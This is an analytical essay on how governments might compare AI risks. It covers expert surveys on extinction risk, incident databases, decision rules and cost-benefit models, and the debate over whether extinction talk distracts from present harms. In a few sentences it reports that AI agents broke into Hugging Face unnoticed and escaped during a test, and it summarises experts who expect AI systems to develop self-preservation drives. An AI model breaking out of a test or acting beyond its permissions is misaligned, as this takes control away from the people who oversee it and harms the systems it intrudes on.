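Asking for one worry also produces low percentages for almost every risk. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into 51 categories, and only 4.5% went under bias and 4.0% under privacy. The low figure for bias doesn't mean AI researchers think it is unimportant. Fears related to extinction were also spread across existential risk, alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). These five categories add up to 12%, though the true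 share may be lower because one answer could be placed in up to three categories. Some people who wrote about malicious use, however, explicitly said they did not fear a rogue machine.

The team sorted the answers by hand, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. One clear advantage of an open question is that it doesn't suggest an answer. Someone who would never have thought of extinction can leave it out, whereas someone asked for its probability has to give a number. Critics worry that people unused to probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller.

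O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. This is fair, but the open-ended question shows only what comes to mind first, not how likely people think any risk is. A government should use the AI Impacts figures to find out whether researchers dismiss extinction, and the open-ended survey to find out what troubles them from day to day.

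### Who answered

Each side also says that the other asked the wrong people. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI catastrophe, and that some researchers think its survey is biased towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that the group paid people to take part. About 15% of those invited in 2023 took part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the figure, but the figure could still be wrong.

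The other survey had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but this matches the share of people who started the survey (7,595 of the 99,516 invited). They used the answers of 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

An extreme case shows how much a survey's results can depend on who answers it. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event began, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are not typical, but timing may also have affected their answers, because the event took place more than two years after the survey, when AI was more capable.

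The subject of a study can have a similar effect. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews were about that subject. Even among these researchers, who knew the subject well, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies.

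### What the disagreement is about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), an earlier survey, asked 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their estimates. Their answers tended to form two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool were more likely to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the danger. Experts who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

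This fairly closely matches the central point of the loss-of-control argument. An expert who thinks people will always be able to switch AI off has little reason to think extinction is likely, however quickly AI improves. The experts were less divided about whether to study the danger, with 77% agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought people generally overstated those risks.

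Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety theory. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a step in the loss-of-control argument. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would help. But people who already fear a takeover are more likely to read about one, so the survey cannot show that ignorance causes scepticism. The worried experts were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. Only one in ten people invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme.

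All these surveys took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some experts may have changed their minds about the off switch since then.

### What incident databases count

Records of actual harm seem to offer a firmer basis for these estimates. People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find, group and classify news reports. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

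The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that the OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. It recorded more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 575 a month, up from roughly 380 a month in 2025. The records include deepfake fraud, impersonation, false content, disputes over automated decisions and misuse of critical services, and cover harm to people's rights, reputations, physical safety and property. One incident can have several of these labels, so a type's share of the labels is not its share of the incidents.

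These records are useful for spotting a new type of fraud or finding cases to investigate, but much less useful for measuring how common a harm is. The World Internet Conference warns that more records do not necessarily mean more incidents, because the totals also depend on what journalists cover and how the software collects that coverage. Records also represent different amounts of harm. A database could count Grok's millions of sexualised images as one incident and the arrest of Trevis Williams as another.

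Harms that build up slowly may never appear in incident databases. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, an AI tutor that could give direct answers improved their practice results in mathematics. After the students lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used it. News reports would not treat one pupil's low exam score as an AI incident. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. It could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, so it is unclear what an incident database should record. Governments need labour statistics, school results and long-term studies to detect such harms.

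A database also cannot contain a disaster that has not happened yet. An empty category may mean that a danger is imaginary, that safeguards have worked so far, or that the first case is still to come. Reports of near misses would help distinguish these possibilities, as they do in aviation, but someone has to notice a near miss and choose to report it. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A database compiled in June 2026 would not have included the break-ins that OpenAI's agents were already carrying out unnoticed.

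## Choosing a rule for comparing unlike harms

Even with perfect records and forecasts, a government would have to compare deaths with lost benefits, and near-certain harms with improbable ones. The rules for doing so disagree, as an example with invented figures shows. A ministry can afford one of three programmes, which all cost the same:

| Programme | What it does | Effect each year |
|---|---|---|
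| A | Tests frontier models | Cuts the chance of an event that would kill 1 million people by 0.01 percentage points |
| B | Polices unsafe AI products | Averts 150 deaths, almost certainly |
| C | Audits the state's own benefit algorithms | Averts 20,000 wrongful refusals, but no deaths |

### Expected harm

If option A cuts the chance of an event that would kill 1 million people by 0.01 percentage points, it averts 100 expected deaths, fewer than the 150 averted by option B. A averts more than B once its cut exceeds 0.015 points. If the event would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, a cut of about two in 100 million would be enough.

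A good argument for the rule is that a ministry making hundreds of such choices will probably save the most people if it always picks the option with the highest expected number of lives saved. The argument is weaker for extinction, because there would be no later choices to even out bad luck.

C cannot be ranked until someone decides how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one death. If the answer is 133 or fewer, C ranks above B. American regulators often value a life at about $10 million, so for C to rank above B, each refusal would have to count as a loss of at least $75,000. That is far too much for a refusal that delays a payment by two weeks, but perhaps not for one that causes a family to lose its home.

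The rule fails most badly when it multiplies a tiny probability by a vast harm. Nobody could measure whether a testing programme cuts the risk of extinction by two in a hundred million, yet a claim that it does would be enough to rank the programme above B. The programme might even add to the risk, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test.

It seems better for a ministry to ask for evidence of how a programme would reduce a risk, and to give no weight to claims without it, than to ignore every probability below one in a million. With that cutoff, the ministry would ignore a danger with a chance of one in 100,000 if someone described it as 20 separate dangers, each below the cutoff. Programme A could pass the evidence test, and its 0.01 percentage points is not absurdly small, since it is close to an American's yearly chance of dying on the road, which is enough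 to make people wear seat belts.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

Some people would rather prevent disaster than do well on average. The strictest rule of this kind, maximin, compares only the worst thing that could happen under each choice. Here it doesn't favour either programme, because the event that kills a million people remains possible under both. The ministry could instead choose the programme that makes that event least likely, which is A. But it would then have to choose A even if B saved 100,000 people.

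A more usable version starts from a range of plausible probabilities. For each action, the government works out the expected result under the most pessimistic probability in the range, then picks the action with the best result. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gives the formula in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*.

Suppose experts put the yearly chance of the event between 0.002% and 0.2%, and agree that A would halve it. At 0.2%, the most pessimistic estimate, A averts 1,000 expected deaths, and the rule strongly favours it. But if some experts doubt that the tests work at all, the most pessimistic assumption is that A achieves nothing, and the rule favours B. The choice therefore depends on whether the ministry applies the rule to the chance of the event or to whether the tests work.

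Economists have also applied worst-case reasoning to the pace of AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a regulator who caps how much a technology may grow from one period to the next and adjusts the cap to the developer's path so far. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about the dangers. But if the technology turns out to be beneficial, the public loses some of the gains. The result supports, in theory, the speed limits that Amodei wants, but it does not show how to verify them.

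### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle lets a government act against a serious danger before it has proof. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes a reason for it that the economists Grant and Quiggin gave in 2013. Suppose a regulator must choose between an option it understands well and one whose results depend on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone will make the second option look better than it is. The 2026 paper expresses this as an inequality, in which the well-understood option is better if the weight the regulator gives to surprises, multiplied by how much better that option would do in them, exceeds what the regulator gives up in the cases it can foresee.

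In the example, this favours A, because regulators mostly know how unsafe products and benefit software go wrong but know much less about how a new frontier model might.

But to apply the principle, a government has to set a probability at which precautions begin. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that might be able to suffer. Under deep uncertainty, a government cannot be confident which side of the threshold a system falls on. The same difficulty applies to the risk of extinction. The paper also says that the principle requires only relatively low-cost measures. It could therefore justify tests, but hardly a long halt to AI, which might itself cause harm by delaying cures until they are too late to help some patients.

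### Rights as constraints

A rule that puts rights first ranks C highest, because the state itself makes the 20,000 wrongful refusals. Few of them would pass a proportionality test. Unlike the other rules, this one distinguishes between harming people and failing to rescue them.

The ministry could respect the constraint without paying for C. It could stop the breaches by switching the algorithms off, go back to slower decisions by officials, and spend the money on B. The right to life also gives A and B some claim to the money. A strict constraint becomes hard to defend when the numbers are lopsided, because few people would put preventing one wrongful refusal, which a court could reverse, ahead of saving 150 lives. Supporters can say that the constraint gives way in an emergency, but then they have to say how many lives must be at risk.

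### Priority to the worst off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the ministry gives every refusal triple weight for this reason, C beats B as long as one death is as bad as 400 refusals or fewer, rather than 133 or fewer.

The rule's ranking depends heavily on what "worst off" means. By income, benefit claimants probably come first. By length of life, a child who dies at 14 is worse off than almost anyone who reaches old age, so B comes first if unsafe products mostly kill the young.

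The same principle, giving extra weight to the worst off, can also count against slowing AI down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that this weighting favors building superintelligence sooner, presumably because people who are already ill or old have the most to gain from it.

### What the next dollar buys

Many organisations follow the risk management standard ISO 31000, which Saeri and colleagues cite. It advises them to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. This can waste money, because a huge risk would get a huge budget even if nobody knew how to reduce it.

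A better rule is to compare what extra money would achieve for each risk. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* explains that when a budget is divided in the best way, the last dollar spent on each risk does the same amount of good. Otherwise, moving money from one risk to another would do more good. This assumes diminishing returns, so that the first dollar spent on a risk achieves more than the last.

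Suppose the first half of A's budget averts 70 of the 100 deaths the full programme is expected to avert, and the first half of B's averts 120 of 150. Funding half of each would avert 190 deaths, more than either programme alone, so part of the ministry's problem was that it considered only funding one programme in full.

The benefit of spending also depends on what others already fund. If an allied government already tests the same models, A might avert only ten further deaths. But if each government relies on the other to run the tests, neither may run them. The rule also doesn't define what counts as a benefit, so the ministry still has to compare refusals with deaths.

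*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, from the World Internet Conference, gives officials a simpler guide. It sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on whether harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time is left to intervene. Potential consequences cover the harm's reach, duration and reversibility. The guide then directs resources to immediate response, monitoring or tests before release. This avoids prescribing one type of action for every risk, but neither dimension measures how much good a particular programme would do.

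### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and catastrophes

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis for road safety and clean air. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it also supports large spending on preventing catastrophes, even if only living citizens count. If they are right, cost-benefit analysis may not favour near-term risks over catastrophic ones, even when officials leave out future generations.

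They use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would pay $7 million in all to prevent one expected death. The argument then runs as follows for the United States:

1. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Based mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, the chance of one from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war is at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade.
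2. A package of safety measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. At least five people in nine would die in such a catastrophe, so the package saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit may come only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
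6. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

These figures are deliberately cautious. With a cut of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second step. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a vast set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and saying that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the number easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On the cautious figures, the package costs more than it is worth to living Americans if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. The 17% matters much less, because it serves only to make a cut of that size believable.

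The argument also gives governments little guidance on AI in particular. More than nine-tenths of the itemised cost is for biological threats, including a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, while AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade. A government could accept the whole argument and still not know whether to put testing frontier models or regulating chatbots first.

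Lower estimates of the danger quickly shrink the estimated benefits. A rough online calculation, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies the method to forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. Reducing that risk by one-hundredth would be worth about $8.4 billion to the United States, or $300 million a year, compared with $21 billion for the same proportional cut in nuclear risk. The tournament's specialists put the AI risk at 5%, which would make the benefit nearly seven times as large.

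### Charles Jones's estimates for AI

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applies a similar method to AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person who divides income between consumption and protection against a single extinction risk, about ten years away. The person should spend more on protection until the next dollar would do as much good as consumption. This gives the formula

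s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on protection, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when that spending rises by 1%. δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's rough minimum values are 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, which suggest spending about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model gives much larger sums. Its baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, in which the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones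 suggests spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it infected. He accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount. The response to Covid-19 shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid death, though in that case they could see the danger in their own hospitals.

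The model's recommended spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, while its specialists put it at 1.1%. A government using the model would therefore spend nothing if it trusted the superforecasters, but a great deal if it trusted the specialists.

Growiec and Prettner's result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is less sensitive to low estimates. Even with the 1% probabilities they associate with the sceptic Yann LeCun, they find that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger.

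Jones's minimum is about 300 times the yearly amount that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI, although both analyses count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of particular measures, whereas Jones assumes a curve that relates spending to risk and does not list projects on which a government could spend $310 billion a year. His work is good evidence that a 1% risk would justify serious spending, but it is a poor guide to how much a government could usefully spend next year.

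### Replies to Jones

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that the value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to avoid extinction. Jones treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier compares this approach with American spending on asteroid defense, which addresses another extinction risk. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This implies a value of $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure. With that value, Jones's baseline assumptions would justify no spending on AI risk.

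Low spending on asteroid defence may be a mistake. Chevalier cites a survey in which only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA, and suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Another explanation is that the benefits cross borders. A country that pays for AI safety protects everyone, so other countries can let it pay, or even speed up their own AI development while it slows down. This is a reason to share the cost by treaty, not to value the lives less.

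Another reply is that a government cannot buy safety separately from AI development. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect that development. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. Slowing AI does not seem to be the only way, since companies can also isolate and monitor their systems better. But if Gans is largely right, reducing the risk would mostly mean giving up growth and delaying cures, and a safety budget does not show those losses.

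Counting only living people can then favour speed. Bostrom's 2026 paper compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It argues that everyone alive today will die eventually, so if superintelligence could greatly lengthen lives, even a high probability of catastrophe may be worth accepting. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls this kind of argument for acceleration "abhorrent". An earlier model by Jones partly supports acceleration. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), explosive growth outweighs the existential risk in that model only if extra wealth keeps its value to people who are already rich or if AI greatly extends life.

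These results are consistent with Jones's case for spending. People who expect AI to double their lifespan have more to lose from an accident, so they should want to spend more on safety while also wanting AI soon. They disagree with cautious people mainly about delaying AI.

### Discounting and future generations

Officials usually give less weight to harms further in the future. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a death in ten years counts about half as much as one today, and a death in a century counts less than one eight-hundredth as much. At 3%, a death in ten years counts about three-quarters as much as one today, and a death in a century about one-nineteenth. If A's disaster could strike only in 20 years, its 100 expected deaths would count as 55 at 3% and 26 at 7%.

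A government has a sound reason to discount future costs, because it could invest the money and have more to spend later. Another reason for discounting is that people prefer benefits sooner, but this is a bad reason to discount other people's deaths, since being born later does not make dying less of a loss.

Counting people who do not yet exist has the opposite effect. In Jones's baseline, adding only as many future people as are alive today raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If the ministry counted 800 billion people in all, A would rank above B if it cut the chance of extinction by about two in ten billion.

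Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots" because it would let a government impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule cuts in risk, which voters would not accept. Someone can value future generations fully and still deny that a government may force unlimited sacrifices on people today, so this objection does not refute every concern for the future.

They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because extra measures soon achieve less. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, so the total risk to civilisation is 1%. A measure that halves either chance removes 0.5 percentage points alone, but only 0.25 if another measure has already halved the other chance. They would spend what citizens are willing to give on refuges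 and other projects that mainly help future people. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

Alexandrie and Eden argue in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that standard population models do not support putting extinction above every other catastrophe, even if all future people count equally. How much worse extinction is depends on whether the population would recover from the other disaster. If a disaster kills a quarter of humanity and the population never recovers, every later generation is also a quarter smaller, so the loss lasts indefinitely. If the population recovers within a century, extinction is far worse.

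### Where the rules agree, and what decides between them

Under every rule, the ministry would reject a programme if another did more for every group of victims at the same price. Every rule also gives the ministry a reason to pay for research that could change its choice. Suppose A is equally likely to avert 200 expected deaths or none. Its average is 100, below B's 150, so the ministry should choose B. But if a study could establish beforehand whether A works, the ministry would choose A half the time and B otherwise, averting 175 deaths on average. The study would be worth up to a seventh of the budget, assuming that each programme's effect shrinks in proportion to its funding.

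Evidence can settle how far a programme would change the probability of harm and what other governments and companies already do, which are two of the most important inputs. The change in probability often matters more than the probability itself, which is what most surveys ask about. A minister has to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as a death and how much weight future people deserve, because studies cannot determine either. The minister should publish these values before officials rank the programmes, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a particular programme.

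## Checking whether attention to one risk takes it from another

According to the distraction claim, attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. A ministry with a fixed budget cannot spend the same dollar on testing frontier models and on auditing benefit algorithms, but attention may work differently. Someone who reads that AI could help to build a weapon can still worry about deepfakes, and may even worry about them more. If the distraction claim is true, a minister who keeps talking about extinction may hurt today's victims even without reassigning any inspectors. If it is false, campaigners on both sides could ask for a larger AI budget together.

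### Four alleged effects

Critics made the claim many times in 2023, usually in a sentence or two. Swoboda and colleagues turned it into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while asking to regulate themselves.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
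- Political leaders focus their bills on AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would leave less attention for present harms. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported. Uuk, a member of the team, works for the Future of Life Institute, so readers should give more attention to the team's evidence than to its conclusion.

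Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. The success of ChatGPT explains this growth better than fear of extinction does, and it probably explains much of the fear too.

Executives are also prominent in the AI debate, but they have long been prominent in those about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. Swoboda and colleagues infer that executives' influence comes from money and power. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but deny that talk of extinction causes the lobbying. This seems right, although executives who already have access to a minister may still find it convenient to talk about extinction.

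Swoboda and colleagues offer little evidence about how companies frame the discussion. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. But a company that apologises for a faulty product may still draw legislators' attention to the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies could cause some distraction if they talked only about future systems and played down current harms.

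Legislation gives better support to the claim that attention to catastrophic risk doesn't take attention from near-term harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The veto is weaker evidence now because California passed a narrower law on frontier models in 2025, but that law and the deepfake bills together show that one state could address both kinds of risk.

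They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can draw attention to others. But they accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want companies to clean their training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover may consider useless.

The reconstructed argument leaves out the simplest way distraction could happen. If a committee has six hours for AI and spends four on bioweapons, it has two left for hiring software, whatever investors or executives do. The critics would then be right, unless the committee gave AI six hours because it feared bioweapons.

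### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so worry about a new threat reduces worry about an old one. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about climate change fell during the Covid-19 pandemic and armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for the theory mixed. Two AI risks may also compete for worry less than a pandemic and climate change do, because a person who distrusts AI for one reason may be more likely to distrust it for another.

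*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether attention to existential risk takes attention from immediate harms. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

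Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Others saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in tone from affecting the answers. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

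The headlines about extinction did frighten people about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim predicts that the same headlines would lower concern about immediate harms, which they mostly did not:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
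|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these p-values because they were testing 69 hypotheses, and with that many, at least one is likely to look true by chance. Researchers usually treat a value under 0.05 as a sign of a real effect. The only result that fits the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed that threshold. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect there between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

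The third experiment also differed in that participants rated every statement about each type of outcome, whereas in the first two they rated one per type, chosen at random. Reading a whole list of present harms could have reminded people of worries that the headlines had pushed aside.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd given that existential harms include the end of humanity. The ten-point scale may have left too little room to rate extinction much higher than harms like misinformation.

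The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect one person's opinions soon afterwards. They cannot show the effect of years of such headlines, and they did not measure budgets or legislative agendas. A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a regulator with one vacancy has to choose between a biosecurity specialist and a discrimination lawyer. Hoes was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that talk of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also treat the effect on agendas, funding and regulators as an open question.

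### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

An online review from late 2023 was the first serious attempt to look beyond individual opinions, and Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on it. The reviewer worked in AI governance and felt closer to the catastrophists, but set out the data openly and called each part of the evidence weak.

The review first looked at policy. In the months after the two open letters, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy, and Biden issued his executive order. Joy Buolamwini had warned that talk of existential harm would shift resources and legislative attention, yet she praised the order as comprehensive. The review counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence of the shift she had warned about.

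Google searches for prominent critics and for topics such as algorithmic bias mostly held steady or rose after extinction entered the news. The author estimated how much interest in existential risk changed interest in each topic, after allowing for interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies) in interest in existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's campaign group, and a fall of 0.3 for copyright. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, a negligible but statistically significant effect.

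These estimates depend on a model that assumed nothing else moved both series at once. That is hard to believe, because a critic who appears on television to rebut a warning about extinction, for example, raises searches for both risks. The author admitted that the model was not accurate.

Critics of extinction talk also seemed to gain followers on Twitter faster than before, and their organisations kept receiving grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a deadline. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so these figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a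 slow shift.

### Research papers since 2020

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva defined safety papers narrowly, as work against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. These rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers, on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total.

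Silva concludes that safety is overshadowing ethics. The paper counts show that ethics lost its lead, but they don't show that researchers left ethics for safety. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the total number of papers nearly tripled. About 88% of the papers from 2025 were classed as neither, so the new safety researchers could have come from almost any part of the field. The gap is wider at the machine learning and language conferences, where most technical researchers publish. Ethics made up 4.2% of papers there in 2025, and safety made up 6.4%.

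Most of the safety papers also don't directly address the scenarios in the open letters. Nearly three-quarters are about how models work internally, how people can attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 deal mainly with biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception or keeping control of a model. Researchers who study a model's internal workings may well be concerned about catastrophe, but the same work can help explain why a model discriminates.

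Silva has stronger evidence that safety researchers rarely discuss who gets hurt. About 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract names Black communities. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, which normally place research on social bias in language models under ethics. Silva therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focus on race, however they were classified. Only three describe racial harm as a matter of safety. Several of the others found that toxicity filters, or training meant to make models safer, disadvantaged speakers of African American English.

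The definition of "AI safety" can affect policy. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a hypothetical research community in which "safety" means only preventing catastrophes from future systems. Research on present harms would automatically rank lower, and governments that wanted advice on AI safety would not ask the people who understand those harms. Those people could be left out even if everyone still cared about discrimination, because an official used the narrow definition to list "safety experts" to invite to a meeting. Developers could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

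Companies already make a similar distinction. Silva notes that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are the main risks covered by the frameworks in which AI developers promise to act when a model becomes dangerous. Few require action when a model treats racial groups differently, though the chipmaker NVIDIA includes large-scale unlawful discrimination and Cohere includes discriminatory outcomes.

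### The visibility gap in government agendas

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, think governments have made the same distinction. They reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models, published up to October 2023, and sorted their findings into 14 categories. These cover effects on individuals, society and the environment, from discriminatory outputs to the exploitation of labour and natural resources. They use the term "visibility gap" for the difference between this research and international meetings that, in their view, put speculative catastrophes first.

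Their review is good evidence that researchers had documented many harms before the Bletchley summit, but weaker evidence about the agendas, because they did not count agenda items, speeches or commitments, or compare meetings before and after the extinction statement. They also started from papers chosen for dealing with algorithmic harm, so their map was bound to show a lot of it.

The British government defended the summit by saying that other forums were dealing with other harms. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues think speculative risks also dominated one of those forums, the G7's Hiroshima process. If they are right, that defence was partly an excuse. A government that divides the work in this way should check that the other forums are actually dealing with the harms it leaves to them.

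Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He distinguished between the opinions of individuals and the coalitions that influence policy, and thought the feared distraction had not occurred in either. He argued that since Biden's order, campaigners on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His view carries some weight because he still thinks a machine takeover is unlikely.

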